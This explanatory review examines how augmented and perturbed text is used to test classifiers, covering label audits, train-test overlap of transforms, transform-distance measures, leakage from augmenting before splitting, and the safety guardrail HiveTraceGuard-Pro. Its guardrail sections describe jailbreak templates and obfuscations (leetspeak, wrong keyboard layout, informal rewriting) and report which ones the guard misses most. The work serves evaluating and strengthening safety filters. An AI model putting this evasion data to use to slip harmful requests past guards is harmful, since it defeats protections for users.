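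More recent audits cover text written by language models. For *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025), annotators checked 4,452 paraphrases by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 of sentences from BBQ, a set of questions that tests language models for stereotyping. A paraphrase was valid only if it followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural. When the instruction was to switch between active and passive voice, about 33% of GPT-4o's paraphrases and 39% of DeepSeek's were valid. When it was to use synonyms, 62% of DeepSeek's were valid. The most common faults were ignored instructions in the voice task and unnatural wording in the synonym task, so the share of invalid paraphrases is only an upper limit on how often the meaning changed.

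GPT-4o did much better in *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project that alters the questions in existing benchmarks. Three annotators rated its paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. Much of the difference is probably because Romanou and colleagues asked for one overall rating of quality, while Chataigner and colleagues required each paraphrase to pass three separate checks.

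Romanou and colleagues also examined the four mechanical transforms they thought most likely to do damage: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. A question passed if it kept the same correct answer and the information needed to find it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 altered questions and passed all but five (99.8%). The failures involved small but essential words. Splitting "greater than" can change the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" can make a relation between quantities ambiguous.

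The human annotators may have rejected more questions than GPT-5 did. Three experts labelled 35 questions for each combination of benchmark and transform, and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. GPT-5 rejected only 0.2% of questions, so most of the disagreements must be questions that it accepted and the experts rejected, provided that both figures refer to the same yes-or-no judgment. A developer could ignore wrong labels on 0.2% of a test, but 6% would be larger than many of the differences between competing models.

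A transform can preserve one of an example's labels while changing another. *EST-PRM* (2026) examines models that score the steps of a mathematical argument. Three annotators checked 500 altered arguments without knowing which type of transform had produced them or how the models had scored them. After a transform that adds steps, the final answer was intact in 99.2% of cases, but the reasoning was still valid in only 96.4%. Removing invalid arguments left 4,687 of 5,000 for the main evaluation.

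A manual check that pools many transforms can miss one that often makes labels wrong. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) reports a manual check of programming tasks altered by 34 different methods. Most kept their meaning, but some of the more aggressive word and character changes risked altering it. The calculated sample size was 381 out of 38,692 tasks. If spread evenly, that is about 11 tasks per method, too few to distinguish a method that makes 2% of its labels wrong from one that makes 15% wrong.

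### Automatic checks

Human audits are expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to check altered text. In a recent example, the perturber library, Tran had Llama-3.3-70B judge whether the original and altered texts in 313 pairs meant the same. Tran also measured edit distance, the number of characters changed relative to the length of the text. A high approval rate is informative only if the edits were substantial, since a judge can easily approve a text that has hardly changed. As a control, Tran included transforms that deliberately change the content, for example by inserting hidden instructions. The judge approved 15% of these on average, compared with 67% for the transforms that are supposed to preserve meaning.

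The judge approved all changes to layout, padding and conventions such as quotation marks, and 74% of word-level changes such as typos and synonyms. These rates don't translate directly into label errors. Tran attributes the low approval of character-level changes to their deliberately altered appearance, and says readers can still recover the meaning. The judge also seems to have approved some pairs it should have rejected, such as a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". All the pairs came from six source texts, and Tran presents the results as a demonstration, not as a validated ranking of the transforms. The check did expose two defects in the library, which Tran fixed.

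Another method checks the label directly instead of the meaning. For *DecisionRobust* (2026), two language models answered each altered question without seeing the original answer, and the question passed only if both gave that answer. People then chose which altered texts to keep, as was done for the adversarial benchmark AdvGLUE. The model check removes questions whose answer has changed, but it also removes hard questions with correct labels if either model gets them wrong. The remaining questions are therefore easier, at least for similar models.

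Simpler filters use measures such as sentence similarity and how predictable the new wording is. Of the paraphrases that passed Chataigner and colleagues' filters, annotators accepted 93% of those in formal style, 67% of those with synonyms, and only 43% of those meant to change voice. When no paraphrase of a sentence passed, the researchers kept the original. This protects the label, but it means that some sentences in the robustness test are unaltered.

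### The labelling rules of HiveTraceGuard-Pro

Most of the synthetic text that Oblakov and colleagues made for training has inherited labels. Besides the mechanically obfuscated rows, it includes 19,398 rows that place harmful requests inside jailbreak templates, which are ready-made texts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. Inheriting the label is reasonable for these rows, since a harmful request is still harmful inside a template.

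Whether the label should stay the same is less clear for disguised benign requests. The policy text supplied with the model lists "leet/base64 hiding request" among the attacks the model should classify as unsafe, but a benign request in leetspeak keeps the label "safe" in the training data. The policy and the labels are consistent if "hiding" means hiding something harmful. An annotator who read the policy literally would label those rows "unsafe".

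The team used language models to generate another 5,300 rows, about 1% of the training data. It chose each label first, then had a model write a harmful or benign text to match. An automatic validator assessed each text independently of its intended label and rejected mismatches, including empty outputs and refusals in place of harmful requests. The team kept the labels of rejected texts, revised the texts by hand, and ran the validator again. This should catch obvious failures, but the accuracy of the labels then depends on the validator.

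The team reused existing labels and didn't have several people label the rows again, so it has no measure of annotator agreement. It states that the reliability of its labels depends on the original sources. For comparison, it cites agreement of about 74% for Aegis, a similar dataset that people did relabel, so annotators evidently disagree about a good deal of safety data even before anyone transforms it.

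Wrong labels in the test set would change how far the model's augmented F1 of 0.852 is from the best achievable score. If 5% of the labels in each class were wrong, a perfect classifier would score about 0.943. The model would then be 0.09 below the best achievable score instead of 0.15.

### Transforms that are meant to change the label

A test made only of label-preserving transforms rewards a classifier for giving the same answer as before. A sentiment classifier that ignored verbs could correctly label a thousand misspellings of "I love pizza" and still call "I hate pizza" positive. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore propose "sibylvariant" transforms, which change an input's label in a known way and return the new label with the new input. For two classes, the flip rate (the share of seeds whose predicted label changes) should be close to 0 after typos and close to 1 after a transform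 that reverses the meaning.

Their transforms are of two kinds. The first changes a text's class, for example by replacing a verb with its antonym or adding "That said, I absolutely hated it" to a favourable review. The second mixes texts from different classes and divides the label in proportion to each text's share of the words. A mixture of two film reviews might be 35% negative and 65% positive. Ordinary F1 can't use divided labels, so the researchers gave partial credit for each class that the classifier recognised.

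They tested BERT classifiers trained on unaltered data. For each dataset and type of transform, they built 100 test suites of 100 examples and averaged the accuracy.

| Dataset | Unaltered | Label-preserving | Label-changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 96.2% | 89.8% | 74.8% |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 95.2% | 89.8% | 82.8% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 99.3% | 90.0% | 84.5% |

Harel-Canada and colleagues interpret lower accuracy as evidence that a test finds more defects, but wrong labels also lower accuracy. One of their label-preserving transforms extracts a few key words from a text and has a language model write a new sentence around them. On IMDB, where reviews average 234 words, accuracy on these sentences was 65.2%, the lowest of any transform type on that dataset. The classifier may have misclassified correctly labeled sentences, or a sentence built from a few words may no longer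 express the reviewer's opinion, which would make its label wrong.

The researchers defend their label-changing transforms by pointing out that training with them gave the highest accuracy on unaltered test data in 16 of 18 comparisons. This suggests that the new labels are usually informative. However, a model can benefit from training labels that are mostly right, whereas every wrong label in a test set causes a correct prediction to be scored as an error. The researchers also advise caution in using heavily modified text to look for defects.

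It can be hard to tell whether a transform preserves the label. Harel-Canada and colleagues give "You are not a good person" as an example of a negation that reverses the label. But they list adding a negation as label-preserving for sentiment, noting that it could go either way and that preserving the label seemed more likely. For contrast sets, people write small label-changing edits by hand, so they can judge each case individually.

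Label-changing tests also change the proportion of positive examples. If 40% of the original examples are positive and a transform reverses every label, 60% of the altered examples are positive. Developers who report F1 for both versions therefore need to recompute it at the same proportion of positives.

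## Training and testing on the same or similar transforms

Augmented F1 can mislead when the test reuses transforms from training, even if every altered example has the right label. Each altered example is a text with a transform applied to it, and either the text or the transform can be new to the classifier.

Suppose the shop trains its complaint filter partly on messages with swapped letters. It could then test the filter on four kinds of altered message:

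| | Swapped letters (used in training) | Digits for letters (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Message from training | "the parcle arrived late" | "th3 parc3l arriv3d lat3" |
| New message | "the kettel leaks" | "th3 k3ttl3 l3aks" |

If the shop swaps letters in new messages and computes F1, it measures only the bottom-left cell, which shows how well the filter generalises to new messages. To learn whether the filter copes with unfamiliar changes, the shop needs to measure the bottom-right cell.

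Results in the two cells can differ a lot, because a simple transform has few possible outputs. The word "refund" has five pairs of neighbouring letters, so a program that swaps one pair can produce only five misspellings of it. Several thousand training messages will probably include all five, mostly in complaints. When "refnud" appears in a new test message, the filter has already been trained on that string. This training doesn't help with "r3fund", "re fund" or the other misspellings that real customers produce.

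If swapped letters were the only errors in the shop's mail, the bottom-left cell would be the right test. Circularity is a problem only when developers use the score to support a broader claim.

### Two versions of one transform

Two transforms with the same name can differ enough to matter. A Russian speaker who forgets to switch the keyboard from English to Russian gets the Latin letter on each key, so "привет" ("hello") comes out as "ghbdtn". The training data and the test set of HiveTraceGuard-Pro both contain text altered in this way, but Oblakov and colleagues originally used different substitution rules for the two. The rules differed on five of the 33 Russian letters: б, ж, х, ъ and ю. The training rule replaced these letters with the punctuation marks on the same keys, while the test rule left them unchanged. For example, "любой" ("any") would become "k.,jq" in training and "kюбjq"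 in the test.

A build trained on the punctuation version missed 67.5% of the harmful requests in the test's version. The team then matched the training rule to the test rule and rebalanced the obfuscated training examples, and the released model, which is the same size, missed 12.5%. The team cautions that the two builds also differ in other ways, so the comparison shows the direction of the change but is not a controlled experiment.

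The team adjusted the training to fit the test, although the old training rule seems closer to what a standard keyboard produces. The lower FNR shows that the model now handles the test's version of the error. It is weaker evidence that the model handles what a forgetful user would type.

The last round of rebalancing before release lowered the FPR on keyboard-layout requests from 0.358 to 0.262 but raised the FNR from 0.061 to 0.125. The released model flags about a quarter of benign requests typed in the wrong layout, compared with 5.3% of the same requests in ordinary Russian. A later round of extra training data lowered the FPR to 0.222 but raised the FNR on altered harmful requests from 0.097 to 0.116, and the team did not adopt it.

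In an earlier series of builds, the team more directly tested the effect of training on a transform by removing the keyboard-layout examples from the training data. The FNR on keyboard-layout requests rose from 0.357 to 0.626, and macro-F1 over altered requests and chatbot replies together fell from 0.836 to 0.735. The team concluded that the model had not generalised to an unseen layout change.

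The build with no keyboard-layout training had an FNR of 0.626, close to the 0.675 of the build trained on the mismatched version. The two builds come from different stages of development, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that training on a near-copy of the transform helped.

A larger model did not necessarily do better either. The team considered using a 32-billion-parameter model as a teacher, whose verdicts would serve as training labels for the small model. On a sample of 1,505 items, the large model flagged 82.7% of the benign keyboard-layout texts, while HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 25.3%. Reading this kind of text appears to be a specific skill that the small model learned from specific examples.

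### Trained and held-out transforms in one test

Anyone who expects HiveTraceGuard-Pro to fail on every transform missing from its training data will find the full results surprising.

| Transform | Training rows | FNR | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol insertion | 6,474 | 0.099 | 0.084 | 0.896 |
| Transliteration | 3,566 | 0.081 | 0.131 | 0.879 |
| Symbol replacement | 6,299 | 0.122 | 0.127 | 0.860 |
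| Random capitals | 6,163 | 0.136 | 0.193 | 0.816 |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 3,548 | 0.125 | 0.262 | 0.790 |
| All lower case | none | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.955 |
| All upper case | none | 0.070 | 0.173 | 0.863 |
| Informal rewriting | none | 0.307 | 0.107 | 0.756 |

Mean F1 is 0.85 on the five transforms used in training and 0.86 on the three held-out ones. This difference is too small to interpret, because augmented F1 varied with a standard deviation of 0.011 when Oblakov and colleagues trained the model three times with different random seeds.

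However, the equal means don't show that training on a transform was unimportant, because the transforms differ in difficulty. Putting a sentence in lower case removes very little information. The two held-out case changes also weren't really new to HiveTraceGuard-Pro, because its base language model had presumably been trained on a lot of lower-case text and some text in capitals, and the team's own training data included random capitals.

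Informal rewriting replaces the words themselves, and none of the listed training transforms resembles it. The model missed 30.7% of the harmful requests in this form, the highest FNR in the table. These misses, about 106 in total, make up nearly a third of all misses on the altered set, although informal rewrites are only one eighth of its examples. Some may be labelling errors of the kind that paraphrasing can cause, but this is the only transform in the table that is clearly different in kind from those used in training.

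The average over held-out transforms therefore depends on which transforms the developers hold out. The two case changes have a mean F1 of 0.91, while informal rewriting has an F1 of 0.756. If the developers had left informal rewriting out of the test, the augmented F1 would have been about 0.864 instead of 0.852.

Training on a test's transforms also doesn't guarantee the highest score on that test. When the team ran other companies' guardrail models on the same altered requests, three scored higher than its own. The best, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, has about 13 times as many parameters as the team's model.

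| Model | Parameters | FNR | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8 billion | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

The outside models were not trained on data from this team's augmentation pipeline, although their developers may have used other obfuscated text. Their scores are therefore better evidence of generalisation to new transforms than HiveTraceGuard-Pro's score is. Among models of the same size, HiveTraceGuard-Pro leads by 0.04, which could come from training on the transforms, from its emphasis on Russian, or from both. The larger Qwen model outscores the smaller one by 0.08, so general ability can matter at least as much as training on the transforms.

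### The same transform with and without training

To separate practice from difficulty, a developer has to compare results on one transform before and after training on it. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, set out the comparison with three accuracies:

- A₀: the classifier trains on ordinary text, and the test is ordinary text.
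- A₁: the classifier trains on ordinary text, and the test is altered text.
- A₂: the classifier trains on ordinary and altered text, and the test is altered text.

A₁ − A₀ shows how much the transform lowers performance when the model hasn't trained on it, and A₂ − A₁ is the gain from training on it. A developer who trains and tests on the same transform sees only A₂, or its F1 equivalent, and cannot tell how much of it came from that training.

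Zhang and colleagues measured these differences for eight text transforms, including keyboard typos, random capitals, leetspeak and shuffled words. They used four kinds of classifier and three datasets. They suspected that the size of the gain depends on how easily a model detects the transform, so they also measured how detectable each transform was. They randomly gave each training text one of two labels, applied the transform to some of the texts with one label, and trained a classifier to predict the labels. Since the labels were random, the classifier could do better than chance only by detecting the transform. On film reviews, leetspeak was the easiest to detect on average and irregular spacing the hardest.

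The transforms that a model detected most easily did the most damage when the classifier had not trained on them, and training on them brought the largest gains. A developer who trains on every test transform will therefore raise the score most on those where the classifier would otherwise have been weakest. Text in the wrong keyboard layout probably belongs in this group, because it looks nothing like ordinary Russian and FNR on it nearly doubled when HiveTraceGuard-Pro was trained without it.

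A developer can extend the same comparison to a whole pipeline by leaving out one transform at a time. With transforms t₁, …, t_k, the developer trains one classifier f on all of them and k further classifiers, where f₋ᵢ trains on all except tᵢ. If Qᵢ is the set of test examples altered by tᵢ, the gap for that transform is

gapᵢ = F1(f; Qᵢ) − F1(f₋ᵢ; Qᵢ).

The average of F1(f₋ᵢ; Qᵢ) over the transforms estimates how well this way of training prepares a classifier for a change the developers didn't include. Each transform is held out once, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of held-out transforms. Removing the keyboard-layout examples amounts to one round of this procedure, measured in FNR instead of F1, with a gap of 0.269.

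The procedure needs k extra rounds of training, which is practical for a small model. HiveTraceGuard-Pro took about 5.5 hours to train on one graphics processor, so leaving out each of its eight training transforms in turn would take about 44 hours. Detecting a small gap would also require repeating each round, because the augmented F1 varies by about 0.01 between runs of the same recipe. For a model that takes weeks to train, a developer might have time to leave out only a few of the transforms in turn.

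Leaving out one transform at a time can understate the F1 gap between seen and unseen transforms, because similar transforms may remain in the training data. If a developer removes random capitals but keeps all upper case, the classifier is still trained on misplaced capitals, and the gap will look small. Similar transforms have to be left out together, but they are not always as easy to recognise as in this example.

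### Measuring how similar two transforms are

Image researchers encountered this problem earlier. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Temme and colleagues reported that networks trained on one kind of distorted image could outperform people on that kind but did poorly on others, even when the training and test distortions were both forms of noise. Researchers who later used the ImageNet-C benchmark commonly excluded its corruptions from their training augmentations to keep the test fair.

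Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that removing exact matches between training and test transforms is not enough. They trained networks to recognise small photographs, using a different type of simple image change for each network, and tested them on motion blur, which none had trained on. Networks trained on geometric changes, such as shifts, still did much better than a network trained on ordinary images, while those trained on colour changes did no better. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each photograph, and slightly shifted copies look like blur when overlaid.

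To find such resemblances systematically, the researchers needed a measure of distance between transforms. They used the last hidden layer of an image classifier, which is the list of numbers from which the network computes its answer. Write g(x) for this list when the input is image x. A transform t moves g(x) to g(t(x)), and the average movement over a fixed sample of images describes the transform:

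φ(t) = average over x of [g(t(x)) − g(x)].

Two transforms t and u are similar if the distance ‖φ(t) − φ(u)‖ is small, meaning that they move the numbers in nearly the same direction and by nearly the same amount. The classifier that supplies g was trained with only the most basic augmentation, so it was not specially adapted to the transforms being compared.

An augmentation method usually produces many different transforms, some of them near a given corruption and others far away. The researchers' "minimal sample distance" takes only the nearest one. If A is a large sample of the transforms that a training method produces and C is a test corruption, then

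d(A, C) = minimum over a in A of ‖φ(a) − φ̄(C)‖,

where φ̄(C) is the average of φ over random instances of the corruption. The researchers drew 100,000 training transforms for A and 100 instances of each corruption.

They chose the minimum distance instead of an average because of an experiment in which they trained networks on images altered by either impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) or motion blur, varied the proportions, and tested on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the average training transform moved steadily away from the test corruption, but the test error hardly changed until the share was almost zero. A network needs to see a kind of change only occasionally to learn it, and the minimal sample distance likewise stays small while a few close examples remain. HiveTraceGuard-Pro may show the same effect in text, since keyboard-layout examples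 make up only 0.8% of its training rows.

The main experiment used nine basic image transforms, five geometric and four involving colour. Each subset of the nine was treated as a training method, giving 2⁹ = 512 methods. The researchers trained a network with each method, measured its error on each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C (a small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C), and compared that error with the distance between the training transforms and the corruption. If distance explains robustness, the methods with the smallest distances should have the lowest errors.

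The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). It was much weaker for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies so much among ordinary images that the features they used may not represent changes in it well.

Some transforms were also close in distance even though their names suggest no resemblance. Solarizing, which inverts the brighter pixels of an image, is close to impulse noise because both insert bright pixels. Patch Gaussian, a training method that adds noise to square patches of an image, is close to glass blur, a corruption that shuffles neighbouring pixels. A developer who sorted transforms by name would group glass blur with the other blurs and consider it held out from training on noise.

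The definition can be applied to data other than images. A developer of a text classifier could compute φ from the classifier's hidden layer for typos, capitals and paraphrases, then group nearby transforms before deciding which to leave out. Testing would be needed to show whether distance predicts errors as well for text as it did for images.

### A second benchmark with unfamiliar corruptions

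If robustness depends on resemblance to the training transforms, gains on one benchmark should shrink on another whose corruptions look different. Mintun and colleagues built such a benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, by writing 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions, patterned noise and obscuring shapes, and using their distance measure to choose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the corruption strengths so that a network with standard training would make about as many errors on both benchmarks. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed, so they did not pick corruptions to defeat particular methods.

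| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

The gains are percentage-point reductions in error compared with standard training. All of them are smaller on the new benchmark. Patch Gaussian and AugMix, a method that blends several altered copies of an image, are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but on the unfamiliar corruptions AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. Someone comparing the two methods only on ImageNet-C would have had no reason to prefer AugMix.

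The researchers tested five strong models that don't rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness, to check whether the new corruptions were simply harder in a way that standard training doesn't reveal. Three had lower errors on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. A vision transformer, for example, went from 44.5% to 41.1%. The other two had slightly higher errors, and the larger rise was from 38.1% to 39.2%. The lack of a consistent loss supports the explanation that the augmented models had benefited from training on transforms that resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

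The size of the loss still depends on the choice of corruptions. All the augmentation methods reduced errors on one corruption, a type of dark-pixel noise, and AutoAugment also did well on one that covers images with a checkerboard. Without these two corruptions, the error would have been 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, almost the same as the 57.4% for standard training, and 54.3% for AugMix. The dark-pixel noise is also conceptually similar to impulse noise, which is in ImageNet-C, so the distance measure may have wrongly classed it as unfamiliar.

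Resemblance between training and test transforms is evidently not the only reason that a gain fails to carry over. Training on images repainted in the style of artworks reduced errors by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.9 on ImageNet-C-bar, although the repainted images resemble none of the corruptions in either benchmark. The researchers suggest that this training mainly helps with fine-grained corruptions, which are less common in ImageNet-C-bar.

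Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to a training set and corruptions to a test set. Both sets are tiny, with around ten basic augmentations and 15 corruptions, so the researchers recommend using one set of transforms for development and a dissimilar set for the final test. The extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for development are too similar to those in ImageNet-C to serve this purpose. By the same reasoning, the eight transforms in the HiveTraceGuard-Pro test are a very small sample of the ways people might alter a request.

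### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent image studies still find larger gains on familiar corruptions than on unfamiliar ones. Siedel and colleagues tested many training methods on both kinds of benchmark. These are some of their accuracies on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Training method | Original corruptions | C-bar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.1% | 46.7% |
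| Random erasing | 48.8% | 52.3% |
| Random erasing and noise | 62.4% | 55.9% |
| TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise | 71.2% | 61.3% |
| Computer-generated images | 51.1% | 50.0% |

Random erasing blanks out part of each training image. Combining it with added noise raised accuracy by 13.6 points on the original corruptions but by only 3.6 on the C-bar ones. The original benchmark contains several types of noise, and training on other types apparently helped with them, even though the researchers had excluded every type of noise in the tests, which makes the comparison fair by the usual rule.

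Random erasing on its own does the reverse, adding less than one point on the original corruptions and nearly six on the C-bar ones. This is probably because some C-bar corruptions, such as the checkerboard, also cover parts of the image. Neither benchmark is therefore a neutral measure of robustness to unfamiliar changes. Computer-generated images, which add more examples of each class instead of imitating any corruption, helped about equally on both.

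*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference for a method that changes the network instead of its training images. Early in training, the method keeps the filters in the network's first layers that respond most similarly to an image and its corrupted copy, and replaces the rest with rearranged copies of those filters. The researchers corrupt the images by changing the contrast and adding noise. They chose this combination after comparing the accuracy of seven options on ImageNet-C and on a version of it with different photographs.

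Their method reduced error on ImageNet-C in all 11 comparisons across different networks and training methods, by between 1.3 and 7.6 points. On ImageNet-C-bar, error fell by 1.1 to 3.7 points in five of the comparisons and changed by less than one point in the other six. Adding the method to AugMix, for example, lowered error from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but raised it from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar.

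ImageNet-C includes contrast changes and several kinds of noise. The method also uses contrast and noise, which may explain why it helps more on ImageNet-C, although Yang and colleagues did not test this. Using ImageNet-C to choose among the seven options could also have increased the gain there, even though no image from the benchmark entered the training data.

### Why broad augmentation still helps

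Augmentation can still improve robustness to changes a network did not train on. In the experiments of Siedel and colleagues, combining TrivialAugment (randomly chosen simple image changes), random erasing and noise added 23 points on the original corruptions and 15 on the C-bar ones. The 23-point gain overstates the improvement in general robustness, but even the smaller gain is large, and it comes from a test designed to be unfamiliar, so the method does more than prepare a network for the test.

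The original ImageNet-C-bar study supports broad augmentation for the same reason. Mintun and colleagues found that training a network on one transform also improves its performance on similar ones, so training on a simple transform can help with more complicated ones, as shifts did with motion blur. Methods that combine many kinds of transform are more likely to include something similar to a new corruption. This is consistent with their results, in which the broader methods generally kept more of their gains than Patch Gaussian did.

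Irrelevant transforms appear to interfere little with relevant ones during training. The researchers generated 100,000 AugMix transforms and ranked them by distance to the test corruptions. Training on only the closest ones improved accuracy by about one point over ordinary AugMix, while training on only the most distant ones reduced it by about five. Developers who don't know which changes will appear in their classifier's inputs can therefore train on many kinds and lose little accuracy on any one of them.

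How much of a gain carries over to unfamiliar corruptions also varies between studies. Yang and colleagues found that AugMix reduced error by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and by 4.6 on the unfamiliar corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, reduced error by 5.0 and 8.0 points respectively. Yang and colleagues used different training settings and a different error scale from the 2021 study, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they do show that gains don't always shrink on unfamiliar corruptions.

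*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports a larger comparison, with 1,440 combinations of image model, training method and dataset. All the models were trained on one kind of adversarial change, a tiny alteration computed to make the model fail. They were tested on clean images, three kinds of adversarial change, and common corruptions such as blur and snow. The study measured how closely the models' rankings matched between each pair of these five conditions. Among the models with the most thorough training, the average correlation was 0.80, so a model that did well in one condition usually did well in the others.

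This is weaker evidence for generalisation than it may seem, because a model that is better at recognising objects will tend to rank higher in every condition, whether or not training on one kind of change prepared it for another. The average also ignores whether each correlation is positive or negative. The average was 0.61 for small models and 0.85 for large ones, so a developer who tests a small model on one kind of change has less reason to expect the same ranking on another.

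## Shared seed texts, datasets and text generators

A test can be circular even if none of its transforms were used in training. Its altered examples may come from the same seed texts, source datasets or language model as the training data, and a classifier can learn to recognise any of these.

### Augmenting before splitting

Suppose the shop has ten labelled messages and makes four altered copies of each, which gives 50 rows. It picks 40 rows at random for training and keeps the other 10 for testing. For any one test row, the chance that the training set contains at least one other version of the same message, with the same label, is about 99.94%.

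Suppose an employee labelled the ten messages by tossing a coin. There is nothing to learn from such labels, but a program that copies the label of the most similar training row will get nearly every test row right, with an F1 close to 1. If the shop instead splits the messages before copying them, with eight for training and two for testing, the program is right about half the time, even though the two sets are the same size as before.

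Using different transforms for the test copies doesn't solve this. A message in capitals has the same words as its lower-case version, so a classifier that ignores case would still recognise it.

In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) found the same mistake in studies that try to predict premature birth from the electrical activity of the uterus, recorded through patches on the abdomen. The studies used a public dataset of 300 pregnancies, of which only 38 ended early. Many researchers therefore used oversampling, a form of augmentation that creates artificial examples of the rarer class. A popular method, SMOTE, picks a real example and a similar one from the same class, then creates a new example between them. If researchers do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, artificial examples in the training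 set can be blends of real test examples, and blends of training examples also end up in the test set.

Most of the affected studies reported AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike F1, it doesn't depend on a threshold, and it stays the same if only the proportion of positive examples changes.

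Vandewiele and colleagues first demonstrated the mistake on random data. They generated 10,000 examples of five random numbers each and randomly labelled 10% of them positive. When they applied SMOTE before the split, a classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 on the "held-out" examples. The AUC was 0.48 when they applied SMOTE after the split and 0.49 without SMOTE.

They then rebuilt 11 published studies that they suspected of oversampling too early. The table shows the six that reported AUC for all the recordings. ADASYN is another oversampling method.

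| Classifier and method | Published AUC | Rebuilt, oversampled before split | Rebuilt, oversampled after split | Rebuilt, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.608 | 0.495 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 | 0.464 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 | 0.438 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.543 | 0.508 |
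| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.507 | 0.491 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 | 0.575 |

The rebuilt classifiers came within 0.05 of the published scores only when the rebuild included the mistake of oversampling before the split. Oversampling itself was not the problem, since doing it after the split still raised scores by 0.02 to 0.11.

The study in the first row is *Prediction of Preterm Deliveries from EHG Signals Using Machine Learning* (Fergus, Cheung and colleagues, 2013). Before oversampling, its classifiers had AUCs of at most 0.61, and most had a recall of zero. The researchers attributed these results to the shortage of premature births in the data. The corrected AUC of 0.608 suggests that the poor results were roughly right.

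The corrected scores don't show that the signals are useless. Vandewiele and colleagues had to fill in details missing from the original papers, and an AUC based on 38 positive cases is imprecise. *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth* (2022) criticises the same mistake. It used a genetic algorithm to search for the most useful measurements, and reports an AUC of 0.945 without oversampling the training data. Its maximum F1 was 0.796, with a standard deviation of 0.138.

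### The overlap audit of HiveTraceGuard-Pro

To split by seed, a developer has to know which rows came from the same text. That is easy to tell for copies a team makes itself, but harder for a corpus like HiveTraceGuard-Pro's, whose rows carry 19,551 different source tags. Oblakov and colleagues therefore searched for overlap by comparing the texts themselves.

While assembling the corpus, they removed training rows that resembled their own test sets. Their first rule compared four-character sequences and removed 92–96% of the candidate rows, so they replaced it with one that compared three-word sequences. Even then, a strict limit removed too many of the benign examples that they had paired by topic with harmful ones. The stage that supplied most of the corpus dropped only exact copies of at least 40 characters. Pairing examples by topic deliberately creates near-duplicates, which a word-matching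 rule can't easily distinguish from leaked test items.

After training, the team scanned all 736,803 texts in the corpus for overlap with the benchmarks it had used for scoring. For each test item, the scan measured how many of its word sequences also occurred in a training text. To test the scan, the team planted test rows in the training data, and the scan found them all, including copies with a fifth of the text missing. Four benchmarks had notable overlap. Two of them contain only attacks, including a set of Russian prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a language model's instructions.

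| Test set | Overlap found | Effect of removing the overlapping items |
|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injection | at least 27.1% | recall of 0.999 changed by less than 0.001 |
| Aegis-2.0, English requests | 21.3% | F1 fell from 0.823 to 0.809 under the strictest rule |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | recall fell from 0.806 to 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 changed by 0.017 |

The Russian set overlaps with the training data because the team also took training data from the collection the set came from, and used some of that collection's rows as seeds for obfuscation. The 27.1% overlap is a minimum, because the scan matches words within one language and misses texts that a transform or a translator has changed. For instance, it can't match "привет" to "ghbdtn", the same word typed in the wrong keyboard layout. It also misses translated attacks, so it found an overlap of only 0.07% in the English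 prompt-injection set, which is a translation of the same 4,417 attacks.

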